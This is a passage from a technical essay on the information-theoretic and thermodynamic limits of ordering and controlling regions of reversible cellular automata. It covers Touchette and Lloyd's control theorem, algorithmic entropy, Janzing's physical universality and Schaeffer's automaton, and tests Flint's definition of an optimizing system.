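| Start | 00 or 10 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| After copying | 00 or 11 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
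| After clearing | 00 or 01 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Copying doesn't order the region. Somebody who reads the memory can now tell what the region holds, but the region hasn't changed, and it is still random to everyone else. Touchette and Lloyd insist on this distinction because control requires an action that changes the region. Clearing is such an action, and it uses up the mutual information that copying created.

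The demon is left with a random bit in its memory. It can't reset that bit by itself, because the pairs 00 and 01 would both have to become 00. It could run the two gates backwards, but this would return the disorder to the region.

The memory also has to start blank. If it starts with an unknown bit m, the same two gates leave m in the region. So if m is random, the region ends up as random as before. If m is 1 with probability 0.11, it has half a bit of entropy, and so does the region afterwards. (A third gate, with the region as the control again, would move the region's old bit into the memory and complete a swap. When m is 0, that gate does nothing, which is why two are enough.)

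A copy can also become outdated. Suppose that after the demon copies the region, a passing pattern flips the region or leaves it alone, depending on a random bit g. The region and the memory then have no mutual information, so the copy alone can't be used to clear the region. The whole grid still holds the missing bit, because anyone with both the memory and g can work out the region's state, but g may be far away by then. When systems lose shared information without interacting, Ebtekar and Hutter count the loss as a form of entropy production, which ends up as heat.

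### Three routes

Daniel C divides the world into an agent, the subsystem that it wants to order, and the rest of the environment, and lists three ways to order the subsystem:

- The agent pushes the disorder out into the environment as waste heat.
- The agent measures the subsystem and takes the disorder into its own memory, as the demon does with both gates.
- The agent uses information that it already shares with the subsystem, as the demon does with the clearing gate alone. No entropy has to rise anywhere.

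Waste heat and memory count the same in the equation, since everything outside the region is environment, but the difference matters to the agent. A record in memory stays in one place, so the agent can use it to undo the operation, but it takes up room that the agent may need later. Releasing heat instead leaves the memory free, but collecting the heat again is usually hopeless.

If a region has eight random cells and the agent holds exact copies of three, it can use this shared information to clear those three without making anything else more disordered. But if the agent made the copies itself, it had already used up three blank memory cells to store them. The exception is information that the agent and the region shared from the beginning, for instance because a designer used the same coin tosses to set both.

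### Fuel and canvas

Blank cells are therefore a resource. Ebtekar and Hutter describe an imaginary organism that runs on them. Its memory holds 20 characters, of which 5 are leftover junk and 15 are zeros. To reproduce, it goes through four steps:

1. It swaps 12 of its zeros for 12 characters of junk in the environment, which leaves a blank space there.
2. It copies its genome into the blank space.
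3. With only three zeros left, it swaps all 17 characters of junk in its memory for 17 characters of food, the string "YummyAlphabetSoup".
4. It compresses the food into 5 characters, which gives it 15 zeros again.

Every step is reversible. The food is useful because it has a pattern, so a shorter string can replace it. An organism that swallows a string without a pattern gains no zeros, and it starves if this keeps happening.

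In the terms of Ben's comment on Flint's essay, the food is fuel and the cleared space is canvas. Ben says the same matter usually can't be both. That is clearly true of a single cell, which can't end up both blank and random, but it is less clear for a patch of cells. Suppose each of 1,000 cells is live with probability 0.11, which makes about 500 bits of entropy. Judging only by the number of possible states, a reversible operation could squeeze nearly all of this entropy into about half of the cells and leave the rest blank. The patch would then supply both fuel and canvas, though each cell would be only one of them.

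Conservation laws can prevent this. Suppose a closed grid of 1,000 cells has exactly ten live ones in unknown places. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible arrangements, or 78 bits, so by counting alone, 78 random cells could hold all the disorder and the other 922 could be blank. But under a rule that conserves the number of live cells, such as Critters, the grid can only move from one arrangement with ten live cells to another. If all of these start equally likely, they stay equally likely forever. The grid looks almost empty, but it is as disordered as the rule allows and contains no fuel.

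### The entropy of a single state

So far, the account uses Shannon entropy, which depends on the probabilities someone assigns. Daniel C finds this odd for a quantity that is supposed to measure what a machine can do. A demon with half its memory blank has a certain amount of room left, and it seems wrong for that amount to change because an onlooker changes their beliefs about the memory's contents.

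Ebtekar and Hutter prefer algorithmic entropy, which belongs to an individual state. For a fully specified configuration x, it is K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer print x and stop. If x is a macrostate that contains π(x) configurations, the definition, due to Peter Gács, is

K(x) + log₂ π(x).

A trillion dead cells have a very low K, because a short program can print a trillion zeros. If coin tosses set the cells instead, K is almost certainly about a trillion, because there are far fewer short programs than configurations. Fewer than one configuration in 2ᵏ has a program more than k bits shorter than the configuration itself.

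For typical states drawn from a simple distribution, algorithmic and Shannon entropy nearly agree. Ebtekar and Hutter argue their case from states where they don't:

- **Knowledge without a knower.** If we declare that a complicated state x has probability 1, its Shannon entropy is zero, as if any machine could clear it. But a machine needs x stored somewhere physical before it can use it. Algorithmic entropy counts the stored copy as part of the world.
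- **The robot's battery.** A robot tosses a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. Shannon entropy suggests that the robot can do about half a charge of work. That's the right average, but this particular robot can do either a full charge or none.
- **Hidden patterns.** A row of cells may look like coin tosses and actually hold the binary digits of pi. Shannon entropy, calculated from coin-toss probabilities, suggests that clearing it will use up one blank cell for each cell in the row. A machine with a short program for the digits can do it almost for free.

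The last case uses a trick of Bennett's. The machine runs the program to make a second copy of the row, and keeps a full record of the computation. It uses this copy to clear the original, as the demon did. Then it runs the computation backwards, which removes the copy and the record. The machine needs plenty of blank cells while it works, but they are all blank again at the end.

The account of region and environment also holds, at least approximately, for single states. Ebtekar and Hutter prove that a reversible operation can change K by no more than about the length of the operation's description. To describe many steps of an automaton, we need only the rule and the number of steps, and even 10⁶⁰ takes only about 214 bits. So on a large grid, the whole grid's K hardly changes, and a large fall in the region's K must be matched by a rise in the environment's K or a fall in the algorithmic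 information they share.

One objection to algorithmic entropy is that it can't be computed. A program that prints x proves that K(x) is at most the program's length, but there may always be a shorter one. Ebtekar and Hutter reply that any useful entropy must have this limitation. Suppose some other measure came with a method for proving that particular states score high. A short program could use the method to find a high-scoring state and print it. A machine with that program could then clear the state by Bennett's trick, removing a large amount of entropy without increasing it elsewhere. This is a good reply, but it doesn't provide a way to calculate the entropy of a given state.

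K also depends on the choice of computer. Ebtekar and Hutter consider two computers so different that translating between them takes a 12-gigabyte program, and calculate that their values of K would still agree to within 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin. That difference is negligible for a physical object, but it is about 100 billion bits, so the bound is useless for a grid with fewer cells than that.

Another problem is that K puts no limit on how long a machine can search for patterns. A row produced by a good code may have a very short program that no machine could find before its part of the grid fell apart. A real machine may therefore do far worse than K would allow with unlimited time.

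The main objection for automata is that the K of an exact configuration barely reflects ordinary disorder. If a Critters grid starts from a simple pattern and turns into an apparent mess, its K stays low, because "run this pattern for a million steps" is a short description. Ebtekar and Hutter avoid this by applying the measure to macrostates, whose changes they treat as random. The resulting entropy doesn't depend on an onlooker's beliefs, but it still depends on how the onlooker groups configurations into macrostates. Their approach also relies on the Markov property, which nobody has established for automata like Critters.

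### Does ordering require knowledge?

The demon needs to know something about the gas, but a person sweeping a floor doesn't need to know where each speck of dust is. Touchette and Lloyd proved a theorem that covers both. Let X be the state of the region before the controller acts, C the action it takes, and X′ the state afterwards. A blind controller chooses C without any information about X. A sighted controller's choice can depend on X. (Engineers call these open-loop and closed-loop control.) The theorem is

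H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X;C),

where B is the largest fall in entropy that any blind controller can achieve from any starting distribution. A controller that does better than B must have at least one bit of information about the region for every extra bit of order.

The original proof applies the conservation of entropy to a closed system. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), give another that assumes no physics, and *Proof Explained* goes through it in detail:

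1. Consider only the occasions on which a sighted controller takes a particular action c. On those occasions it does exactly what a blind controller that always takes c would do, so the entropy falls by at most B: H(X′|c) ≥ H(X|c) − B.
2. Averaging over all the actions gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − B.
3. Somebody who doesn't know which action the controller took is at least as uncertain about the result, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C).
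4. Therefore H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X|C) + B. The difference H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information I(X;C).

*Proof Explained* illustrates the theorem with a guessing game. A computer draws one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player enters a string. If they match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it drew. The player wants to minimize the output's entropy, and may be able to see the first few bits of the drawn string. A simple strategy is to enter the visible bits followed by 1s.

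| Bits seen | Drawn strings that become 00000 | Entropy left | Fall in entropy | Theorem's limit on the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4.94 bits | 0.06 bits | 1 bit |
| 1 | 3 | 4.85 bits | 0.15 bits | 2 bits |
| 2 | 5 | 4.64 bits | 0.36 bits | 3 bits |
| 4 | 17 | 2.83 bits | 2.17 bits | 5 bits |
| 5 | 32 | 0 bits | 5 bits | 6 bits |

A blind player gains only 0.06 bits in the game as described, but B is 1 bit here because it allows any starting distribution. If the computer drew only 00000 or 11111, with equal probability, a player who always entered 11111 would reduce the entropy from 1 bit to 0.

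Seeing the fifth bit lowers the entropy by another 2.83 bits, much more than any of the others does. This doesn't break the theorem, which limits the total fall in entropy but not the fall from each further bit. Information also doesn't guarantee success. A player who sees the whole string but enters the opposite of every bit has 5 bits of information and never matches, so the entropy doesn't fall at all.

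We can also use the theorem in reverse, to infer how much information a controller must have from how much it lowers the entropy. This estimate may be too low. If we knew only that the player who looks at four bits lowers the entropy by 2.17 bits, we could conclude that the player has at least 1.17 bits of information. *Proof Explained* suggests watching the same player under other starting distributions. If every drawn string ends in 1, this player always matches and removes all 4 bits of entropy, which proves that the player has at least 3 bits of information.

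The theorem would be false if it made the more natural comparison, between a sighted controller and a blind one that starts from the same distribution. For example, suppose the game is changed so that a wrong guess makes the computer output a random string other than 00000, and the computer draws one of two known strings with equal chances. A player who sees the string lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0. A blind player guesses wrong half the time and raises it to about 3.48 bits, so one bit of information makes a difference of almost 3.5 bits.

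### Poor sensors and constant disturbance

Real controllers often have unreliable information. In Touchette and Lloyd's example, a controller reads a cell through a sensor that is sometimes wrong, then flips the cell or leaves it alone. Neither action lowers entropy by itself, so B is zero. If the cell is random and the sensor is right three times out of four, the controller has about 0.19 bits of information. Flipping the cell whenever the sensor reads 1 lowers the cell's entropy by that amount, the most the theorem allows.

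The same policy raises the cell's entropy if the cell is already fairly orderly. Suppose the cell holds 1 only 10 percent of the time, so that its entropy is 0.47 bits. The sensor is wrong a quarter of the time, and whenever it is, the controller leaves the cell at 1. This raises the entropy to 0.81 bits, so the controller would do better to ignore the sensor.

Keeping something in order can also take a steady supply of information. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a chaotic system, the logistic map, in which small uncertainties about a number grow at every step. Near the four points where they tried to hold the number, the uncertainty grew by 0.25 to 0.79 bits per step, so a controller had to gather at least that much information per step to offset the growth. A controller whose sensor rounded the number came close to this limit, while one with random noise in its sensor did noticeably worse.

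A machine that keeps a region of a reversible automaton tidy while unpredictable gliders arrive would have to keep working, as Flint's builders do when somebody keeps knocking down their walls. Every glider that might or might not come adds to the region's uncertainty, and the machine must keep moving that uncertainty out.

### Blind ordering in Life and in reversible worlds

How much a controller can do blind depends on the rule. In Life, B can be positive because the rule merges states. An eater, for example, absorbs a glider whether or not anyone knew the glider was coming. In the extreme case that *Proof Explained* describes, one action sends every state to the same result, so a blind controller does as well as an informed one. So when a region of a Life grid becomes more orderly, we can't conclude that anything there had information about the region.

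Suppose that, in a reversible world, each available action only permutes the region's states, like the controller that flips a cell or leaves it alone. A permutation never changes entropy, and choosing between permutations at random cannot lower it. B is therefore zero, and any fall in entropy must come entirely from information. *Proof Explained* asks for a version of the theorem about description length, and Ebtekar and Hutter's analysis of the demon already provides one for this special case. The demon can lower a system's K by at most the algorithmic information that its measurement shares with the system, apart from small corrections and rare exceptions.

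In a reversible world, a machine with n blank cells in reserve can swap them with the n cells of a random region. It does the same thing whatever the region holds, so it needs no information about the contents, and the region's entropy falls from n bits to zero. The swap permutes the joint states of the region and the reserve, but it doesn't permute the region's own states, because it sends them all to the same blank state. B is now n bits, and the region's old contents fill the reserve.

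The region and environment account combines blank cells and knowledge in one limit. If the environment has m two-state cells, its entropy can't rise above m bits, so

fall in H(R) ≤ m − H(E) + I(R;E).

The difference m − H(E) is how much more entropy the environment can hold. Suppose a region of 50 random cells lies in an environment of 100 cells, of which 30 are blank, 20 are copies of cells in the region, and 50 are random and unrelated. The environment has 70 bits of entropy, so it can hold 30 more, and it shares 20 bits with the region. The region's entropy can therefore fall by at most 30 + 20 = 50 bits, which is just enough to clear the whole region. A machine could reach this limit by using the copies to clear 20 cells and swapping the other 30 with the blank cells.

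Touchette and Lloyd's theorem doesn't count the blank memory that a controller in a reversible world must use up to get its information. Their own model of a sensor is a controlled-NOT gate that writes to a memory cell set to 0, like the demon's copying gate. Reading a random cell therefore uses up one blank cell, and so does swapping the random cell for a blank one without reading it.

If the region has a pattern, a machine that can examine it needs fewer blank cells to clear it. Suppose ten live cells lie somewhere among 1,000. A machine that can't examine the cells must swap all 1,000 for blanks to be sure of clearing the live ones. A machine that can find the live cells needs only about 100 cells of memory to list their addresses, or 78 if it compresses the list as far as possible. (This assumes a rule that lets live cells disappear, unlike Critters.) The cells the first machine swapped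 out are still nearly all blank, but it would have to find the live ones among them before it could reuse the rest.

If a region of a reversible automaton loses 1,000 bits of entropy, something outside it must have supplied 1,000 bits of room to hold entropy, information shared with the region, or a combination of the two. We can't tell which by observing the region alone.

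## Can any region of a reversible automaton be steered at will, and at what cost?

A machine with room for entropy can't always use it, as the indestructible squares of the billiard ball automaton show. How far a designer can steer a region therefore depends on the rule. In 2010, Janzing asked whether any rule allows complete control.

### Physical universality

Janzing calls an automaton physically universal if a designer can transform any finite region in any way just by preparing the cells around it. The test works like this:

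1. Somebody chooses a finite region and a function that assigns a new pattern to every pattern the region could hold.
2. The designer, who knows the function but not the region's present pattern, sets the cells outside the region.
3. The rule runs for a number of steps that the designer has fixed in advance. Nobody touches the grid again.
4. At the end, the region must hold the pattern that the function assigns to its original one.

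The function might make every live cell in a 1,000 by 1,000 square dead and every dead cell live, an example the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses in a blog post about Janzing's question. The designer would have to build a machine outside the square that takes apart whatever the square contains and replaces it with the inverted pattern.

The machine has to work for every starting pattern and carry out every function. Janzing uses a simple automaton to show why producing a chosen pattern would be too weak a test. Every cell in a row copies its left-hand neighbour at each step, so a designer can produce any pattern in a region by placing a copy further left and waiting for it to arrive. But the automaton only shifts patterns along the row and can't compute anything.

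Physical universality also requires more than the ability to compute. In *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*, Aaronson imagines a world whose inhabitants can build a computer to search for counterexamples to Goldbach's conjecture, but can't build a shelter against a hail of live cells or even find out whether the hail is falling.

Janzing wanted to treat a controller as the same kind of thing as whatever it controls. In a physically universal automaton, the machine around a region is itself a pattern in a larger region, so a larger machine can take that machine apart and rebuild it. No cells are reserved for programs and protected from interference.

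In Flint's control question, a designer sets a small corner of the grid and tries to control the whole grid, whereas in Janzing's the designer sets everything outside a finite region and tries to control only that region. The counting bound still applies, but physical universality guarantees that some preparation of the surroundings will produce the desired result in the region.

### What Life and the billiard ball automaton lack

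A five-by-five region is enough to prove that the Game of Life isn't physically universal. Suppose the region is either empty or holds a single live cell in its centre. The live cell dies at the first step. Cells outside the region are too far away to keep it alive or be affected by it, so the two histories are identical from then on. This rules out any function that assigns different results to the two patterns, including inverting the region and even restoring its original pattern at a later step.

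Irreversibility makes clearing up easier in Life but makes precise control impossible. Janzing credits Luke Schaeffer with observing that every physically universal automaton must be reversible.

A reversible automaton can have regions that can't be steered from outside. In the billiard ball automaton, indestructible squares can form a sealed box. A designer outside the box can't find out whether a particle is bouncing around inside, let alone remove it, even though the automaton loses no information.

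### Schaeffer's automaton

Schaeffer answered Janzing's question in 2014 with a reversible block automaton closely related to the billiard ball automaton. Each two-by-two block rotates 180 degrees unless exactly three of its cells are live, in which case it stays unchanged.

| Live cells in block | Billiard ball | Schaeffer |
|---|---|---|
| None or four | no change | no change |
| One | moves to opposite corner | moves to opposite corner |
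| Two, side by side | no change | both move straight across |
| Two, on a diagonal | move to other diagonal | no change |
| Three | no change | no change |

We can think of each live cell as a particle that flies diagonally in one of four directions. Two particles that meet pass through each other. If two particles meet head-on and a third arrives in the same block, the third reverses direction. All the automaton's computing relies on this collision. The total number of particles never changes, but that doesn't limit what a designer can do to a region, because particles can enter and leave it.

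The rule has no walls, because a finite group of particles always flies apart. Schaeffer's Diffusion Theorem, in the form that Janzing and Wocjan (2018) use in *Does universal controllability of physical systems prohibit thermodynamic cycles?*, concerns a square that may hold any pattern while every cell outside it is empty. If the square is s cells wide, it is empty after s steps and stays empty. (Janzing and Wocjan count each block as one cell and two ordinary steps as one. The statement is the same in either unit.)

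The proof tracks where particles could be:

1. Put a marker on every cell of the square. Let the markers fly in straight lines, as lone particles would, without ever turning back.
2. The markers that enter a given block at a given moment come from four places, one for each direction of flight. These places lie in two columns and two rows. The number of them inside the original square is the number of those columns that cross the square, multiplied by the number of those rows that do. The product can be 0, 1, 2 or 4, but never 3.
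3. A block with at most two markers has at most two particles, so it makes a half turn and the particles move with the markers. In a block with four markers, a particle may turn back, but it still ends up on a marked cell because all four cells are marked.
4. Every particle is therefore always on a marked cell, and after s steps all the markers have left the square.

In a square 1,000 cells wide, the last block with four markers occurs within 500 steps. After that, the particles stop colliding and fly away in four clouds, one in each diagonal direction.

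Schaeffer's construction uses this scattering. To carry out a function on a square, it goes through the following stages:

1. **Scatter.** The cells next to the square are empty, so its pattern breaks up into four clouds. Because the rule is reversible, the clouds together contain everything there was to know about the pattern.
2. **Catch.** Particles that the designer has placed further out intercept the clouds and decode them into a sequence of bits.
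3. **Compute.** More prepared particles collide with these bits so as to act as a logic circuit for the function.
4. **Reassemble.** The circuit's output becomes four new clouds, which fly back to the square and collide to form the required pattern. To find the right clouds, the designer can run the rule backwards from that pattern, since patterns also scatter in reverse.

This takes time at most polynomial in the sizes of the region and the circuit. Schaeffer also ran the construction in Golly, a cellular automaton simulator.

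Aaronson points out that a finite number of particles on an otherwise empty grid can run any logic circuit but can't keep computing indefinitely, because they soon scatter. Aaronson also calls the construction "wildly sensitive" to noise, and one misplaced particle can spoil it.

### Many patterns to one

Swapping a random region with blank cells is enough to send many patterns of the region to one. Schaeffer's automaton can clear a region without any machinery. A 1,000 by 1,000 square with empty surroundings clears itself within 1,000 steps, whichever of its 2^1,000,000 patterns it started with. If the square was filled by coin tosses, the four clouds that leave it carry away a million bits of entropy.

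The designer must prepare cells in advance to do this. Nothing more than 1,000 cells away can reach the square in time, so emptying the 8 million cells within that distance is enough. By the counting bound, preparing fewer than a million cells could not guarantee an empty square.

The same thing works for any function f. The designer sets aside a blank scratch area, and the machine carries out this operation on the region's pattern x and the scratch area's pattern m:

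(x, m) → (f(x) ⊕ m, x),

where ⊕ means flipping each cell of the first pattern wherever the second has a live cell. The operation never merges two pairs. The second part of the result gives x, from which we can compute f(x) and then recover m. If m is blank, the region ends up with f(x) and the scratch area with the region's old pattern. Somebody who looks only at the region sees a many-to-one function. Janzing makes the general point that a many-to-one function is a one-to-one function seen through a smaller window.

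The 2017 version of *A One-Dimensional Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*, by Ville Salo and Ilkka Törmä, outlines an automaton in which a designer can apply any one-to-one function to a region without leaving a record of the old pattern in the surroundings, which end in the same state whatever the region held. This answered one of Schaeffer's open questions. A many-to-one function can't be carried out this way, because two configurations of the whole grid would merge.

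### A one-dimensional version

Schaeffer's particles move in a plane, so they can go around one another. Salo and Törmä (2015) showed that a single row of cells is enough. Each cell can hold up to one particle of each of four kinds (fast right, slow right, slow left and fast left), so it has 16 possible states. Fast particles move two cells per step and slow ones move one. If both fast particles are in the same cell after moving, any slow particle there reverses direction. If both slow particles are in the same cell, any fast particle there reverses.

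These collisions can carry out logical operations. Suppose a slow particle enters a cell heading right if statement A is true, and is absent otherwise. At the same moment, a fast particle always enters the cell from the right, and another enters from the left only if statement B is true. If B is true, the two fast particles reverse the slow one's direction. A slow particle therefore leaves to the left if A and B are both true, and to the right if A is true and B is false.

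The machine works much as Schaeffer's does. The region's pattern scatters, prepared particles gather the pieces into a formation, a circuit processes them, and the results converge on the region. On a single row, every prepared particle must cross the paths of many others and could collide with them by accident. Salo and Törmä avoid this by moving one particle at a time. The collisions that redirect a particle can be timed in many ways, and each existing path rules out only a few of them, so some timing always works if the machine allows enough time.

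### How to measure the cost

Both constructions show that control is possible, but give little indication of how few resources it could require. Janzing and Wocjan measure the resources for an operation by counting the cells that the designer has to prepare around the region. The count includes every cell whose state matters, even if it only needs to be empty.

A computation in Life starts from finitely many live cells on an otherwise dead grid, and computer scientists usually ignore the energy needed to set the dead ones. Janzing and Wocjan instead assume that the state of every cell is unknown until someone sets it. Landauer's principle gives a minimum energy for setting each cell, so the minimum total is proportional to the number of cells. A machine that needs an infinite empty grid around it would therefore take infinite energy to prepare.

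Janzing and Wocjan admit that the measure is crude. In a cold world, most cells are already empty, and emptying the rest takes few bits. If each cell is live with probability 0.01, guaranteeing that a given cell is empty takes only log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.014 bits, while guaranteeing that it is live takes about 6.6 bits. They reply that this doesn't affect how the number of bits grows with the number of cells. Guaranteeing that a million cells are empty would still take about 14,500 bits, and two million would take double that.

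The cell count is also for one exact pattern, although many patterns might work equally well. Janzing's free energy includes them all, because it is −log₂ of the measure of the set of acceptable configurations. Suppose a device works unless two particular cells are both live. Three of the four combinations are acceptable, so the free energy is log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits. If the designer instead empties one of the two cells, the preparation takes 1 bit.

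Neither measure includes the difficulty of working out the preparation. Both count what must be available at the start, whether or not it gets used up. Janzing argues that if the resources needed to repeat an operation keep growing with the number of repetitions, the designer can't be reusing the same ones, even though nothing has visibly consumed them.

The preparation must also be positioned exactly. In *Simple negative result for physically universal controllers with macroscopic interface*, Janzing (2018) considers a designer who can specify only the share of cells in each state within large areas, within some tolerance. Suppose such a preparation flips one particular cell and leaves its right-hand neighbour unchanged. Moving the whole preparation one cell to the right hardly changes the shares, so it still meets the specification, but it now flips the neighbour. The specification therefore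 cannot guarantee that the neighbour stays unchanged, so no automaton is physically universal for a designer who controls only macrostates of this kind.

### What it costs to keep one bit

Janzing and Wocjan prove that in every physically universal automaton, a designer can arrange a series of operations with one preparation. The designer first finds a preparation for the last operation, then makes the operation before it produce that preparation along with its ordinary result, and so on back to the first. If the number of prepared cells grows more slowly than the number of operations, the number of prepared cells per operation approaches zero, and Janzing and Wocjan say the machine works in a thermodynamic cycle.

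In Schaeffer's automaton, no machine can do this. If a device and the region it acts on fit in a square less than t cells wide, and everything outside is empty, the Diffusion Theorem guarantees that the region will be empty after t steps, whatever it held before. The device therefore can't apply a one-to-one function to the region, or even leave it unchanged, because a one-to-one function gives different results for different patterns. To do either after t steps, the device must span at least t cells.

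Because a device could span a great distance with only a few cells, Janzing and Wocjan also prove a bound on the number of prepared cells, again counting each block as one cell. A device needs at least n/4 − 1 other prepared cells to restore one cell n times. Their argument starts with a live particle in the cell and puts markers on the device. Each block has four markers, and each marker passes any given place at most once. The particle's cell must be occupied at n later moments, which requires at least n markers and therefore at least n/4 blocks, including the one to be restored.

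This argument assumes that the markers always fly straight. That is safe if the blocks fill a square. But scattered blocks can send exactly three markers into one block, and if all three have particles, one particle turns back onto an unmarked cell. A slightly different count avoids the problem:

1. List the columns and rows of blocks that contain any part of the device or the block to be restored. Put markers on every block where a listed column crosses a listed row, and suppose that everything else is empty.
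2. The number of markers entering a block is again a product of two numbers from 0 to 2, so it is never three. Particles stay on marked cells.
3. A marker can reach the restored block after t double steps only if it started in a column exactly t blocks to the left or right.
4. Restoring the block at n different times therefore requires parts of the device in n different columns, and so at least n prepared blocks.

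Janzing and Wocjan's conclusion still holds, with a bound about four times as high. Flipping a bit n times restores it about n/2 times, so the cost of flipping also grows at least in proportion to n.

Janzing and Wocjan describe a simple device that switches a cell on and off. A line of particles moves diagonally through the cell, with a gap after each particle. The cell is live when a particle passes and dead when a gap does. For n switches the line must be about n blocks long, and the designer must also protect it from stray particles. Two strays that meet head-on in the path of a line particle will turn it back. To prevent this, the designer must know the state of at least one of the two distant cells from which the strays could come, for each line particle and each point on its path. The number of such pairs of cells grows with the square of n, so the designer must know far more than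 the lower bound requires.

The designer could also make the line produce any sequence of live and dead states by choosing where to put the gaps, because the whole sequence is laid out in advance. Janzing and Wocjan doubt that something so elaborate deserves to be called a solution to the simple task of switching a cell on and off.

### A cell that flips for ever

The billiard ball automaton can do the same job for ever at a fixed cost. Janzing and Wocjan enclose a flipping pattern in an impenetrable wall. A version with 20 prepared cells looks like this, with O for a live cell, a dot for a dead one and a question mark for a cell that may be in any state:

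```
before     after

OO??OO     OO??OO
OOO.OO     OO.OOO
OO.OOO     OOO.OO
OO??OO     OO??OO
```

The wall consists of four indestructible squares, two on each side. At every second step, the four cells in the middle form one block, and its diagonal pair of live cells moves to the other diagonal. At the steps in between, each of these four cells shares a block with two side-by-side live cells from the wall, and the rule leaves such blocks unchanged, so the middle cells keep flipping whatever the rest of the grid contains.

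With the same wall, 16 prepared wall cells preserve four bits in the middle forever. Applying the billiard ball table twice to a block restores it, so any of the 16 possible patterns in the middle returns every four steps. The number of prepared cells per step approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

In ordinary Life, a blinker with unknown surroundings has no such guarantee, because something may hit it. Janzing and Wocjan point out that a third cell state would solve this, a brick that never changes and counts as dead to its neighbours.

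No machine outside the wall can read or change the four bits, so the memory is protected but also can't be controlled. A designer who wants to store something there has to set the cells directly at the start.

### Control against protection

Janzing and Wocjan describe this as a trade-off between stability and controllability. In a physically universal automaton, every region responds to some arrangement of its surroundings, so an unknown environment can accidentally cause any change that a designer could cause. The designer can't remove this sensitivity, but can arrange the surroundings so that nothing harmful reaches the region for a while.

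The linear costs come from the scattering in Schaeffer's automaton. Janzing and Wocjan find that the span of a device must also grow in proportion to time in Salo and Törmä's one-dimensional automaton, where patterns scatter too. Nobody has shown that these rates hold in every physically universal automaton. A weaker result does. Janzing proved that no finite preparation can hold a pattern for ever:

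1. Suppose some finite preparation keeps a pattern in a region from step T onwards, whatever the rest of the grid contains.
2. Choose a second area, at least T cells away, with the same shape as the region and its preparation together. By physical universality, some arrangement of the remaining cells makes the two areas swap contents.
3. Information travels at most one cell per step, so the swap takes at least T steps.
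4. When the swap is complete, the region holds whatever was in the corresponding part of the second area, which could be anything. This contradicts the assumption that it still holds the pattern.

Janzing also quantified the leak. Suppose preparing 20 two-state cells is enough to swap a region of 100 cells with a neighbouring one. In random surroundings, those 20 cells have about a one-in-a-million chance of being in the right states, in which case the region fills with 100 bits of entropy from its neighbour. So on average, at least 100/2²⁰ bits, or about 0.0001, have entered the region by the time the swap would be complete. If the swap needed only 10 prepared cells, the region would be easier to control but harder to isolate, because the figure would rise to about 0.1 bits.

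These general results don't rule out a wall of n cells that usually protects a region for 2ⁿ steps, or even one that always does, as long as it eventually fails. The number of wall cells per step of protection would approach zero as n grew. Schaeffer's automaton can't have such a wall, but another physically universal automaton might.

Janzing has a stronger result for automata that mix in the weaker sense, on average over time. In these automata, restoring a region of ten two-state cells k times at regular intervals takes at least 10k bits of free energy, or 10 bits per restoration, averaged over all sufficiently long intervals. The result assumes that such a series is possible at every long interval, and Janzing doesn't know whether physical universality implies this kind of mixing.

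### Since 2018

Janzing and Wocjan ended by asking whether any physically universal automaton can repeat an operation at a cost per operation that approaches zero, and whether any can store information at a cost per step that approaches zero. Both questions still appear to be open, as does Schaeffer's related question of whether a physically universal automaton must scatter its patterns.

*A Physically Universal Turing Machine* (Salo and Törmä, 2020), the closest later work, uses a different kind of system, in which a single head moves over a two-dimensional grid of bits and changes only the cells near it. Everything else stays still, so a pattern far from the head needs no protection until the head returns, which may make it easier to store. However, their definition of physical universality allows only one head on the whole grid and covers only regions that contain it at the start. It also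 requires the starting patterns to have histories that never coincide when the rest of the grid is blank. The machine therefore shows that physical universality doesn't require constant motion everywhere, but not how to protect a pattern from surroundings full of unknown activity. Salo and Törmä conjecture that a one-dimensional machine of this kind exists, but have no candidate.

Other researchers have studied steering a region from its edge. In *New Characterization of regional controllability and controllability of deterministic cellular automata*, Dridi (2025) lets a controller set the two cells on either side of a one-dimensional region at every step, and asks whether the region can go from any pattern to any other. Dridi proves that certain blocking patterns make an automaton uncontrollable, much as sealed walls do in the billiard ball automaton. *Regional Controllability of Cellular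 Automata as a SAT Problem* (2025) translates the question for elementary automata into whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula.

This kind of control is easier than Janzing's because the controller may choose different actions for different starting patterns and can intervene at every step from outside the automaton. A rule could pass Dridi's test even if no machine built from the automaton's cells could supply the right boundary states at the right times, and the test doesn't measure the resources needed to supply them.

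## Which definitions of optimization survive in a reversible world?

A reversible automaton can turn many different patterns in a region into the same one, provided it moves the original pattern elsewhere. Whether this counts as optimization depends on the definition, and two small machines are enough to test the main definitions.

The machine in Life is an eater. Each of ten well-spaced places along the path to it has an independent 50% chance of starting with a glider. All 1,024 possible starting configurations end with only the eater on the grid.

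The reversible machine, which we call a sweeper, swaps the contents of a ten-cell region with those of ten reserve cells. The region starts random and the reserve starts blank, so the region ends blank and the reserve ends with the region's old pattern. In the automaton that Salo and Törmä outlined in 2017, a designer can carry out a swap like this without leaving a record anywhere else. The sweeper also has 1,024 starting configurations, but each leads to a different outcome.

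### Flint's optimizing system

*The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that has a target set smaller than its basin of attraction and recovers from disturbances. The eater meets this definition because its basin includes the 1,024 starting configurations, its target is a single configuration, and adding or removing a glider on the path does not change the result.

For the sweeper, the target is the set of all grid configurations in which the region is blank. In these configurations the reserve can hold any of 1,024 patterns, so the target has at least 1,024 members. The basin has exactly 1,024, because the region can hold any pattern but the reserve must be blank. The target is therefore no smaller than the basin.

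Daniel Filan pointed out that some definitions would count a bottle cap as an optimizing system, since a cap confines water molecules to a small part of the places they could be. One reason Flint gives for not counting it is that the molecules were in the bottle to begin with, so the basin and the target are the same set.

No cleverer machine could avoid the problem, because a reversible rule never merges configurations of the whole grid.

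The sweeper differs from the bottle cap if we count only the region's patterns. The sweeper maps 1,024 patterns to one, while a sealed wall in the billiard ball automaton, which closely matches a bottle cap, maps the 16 patterns inside it to the same 16.

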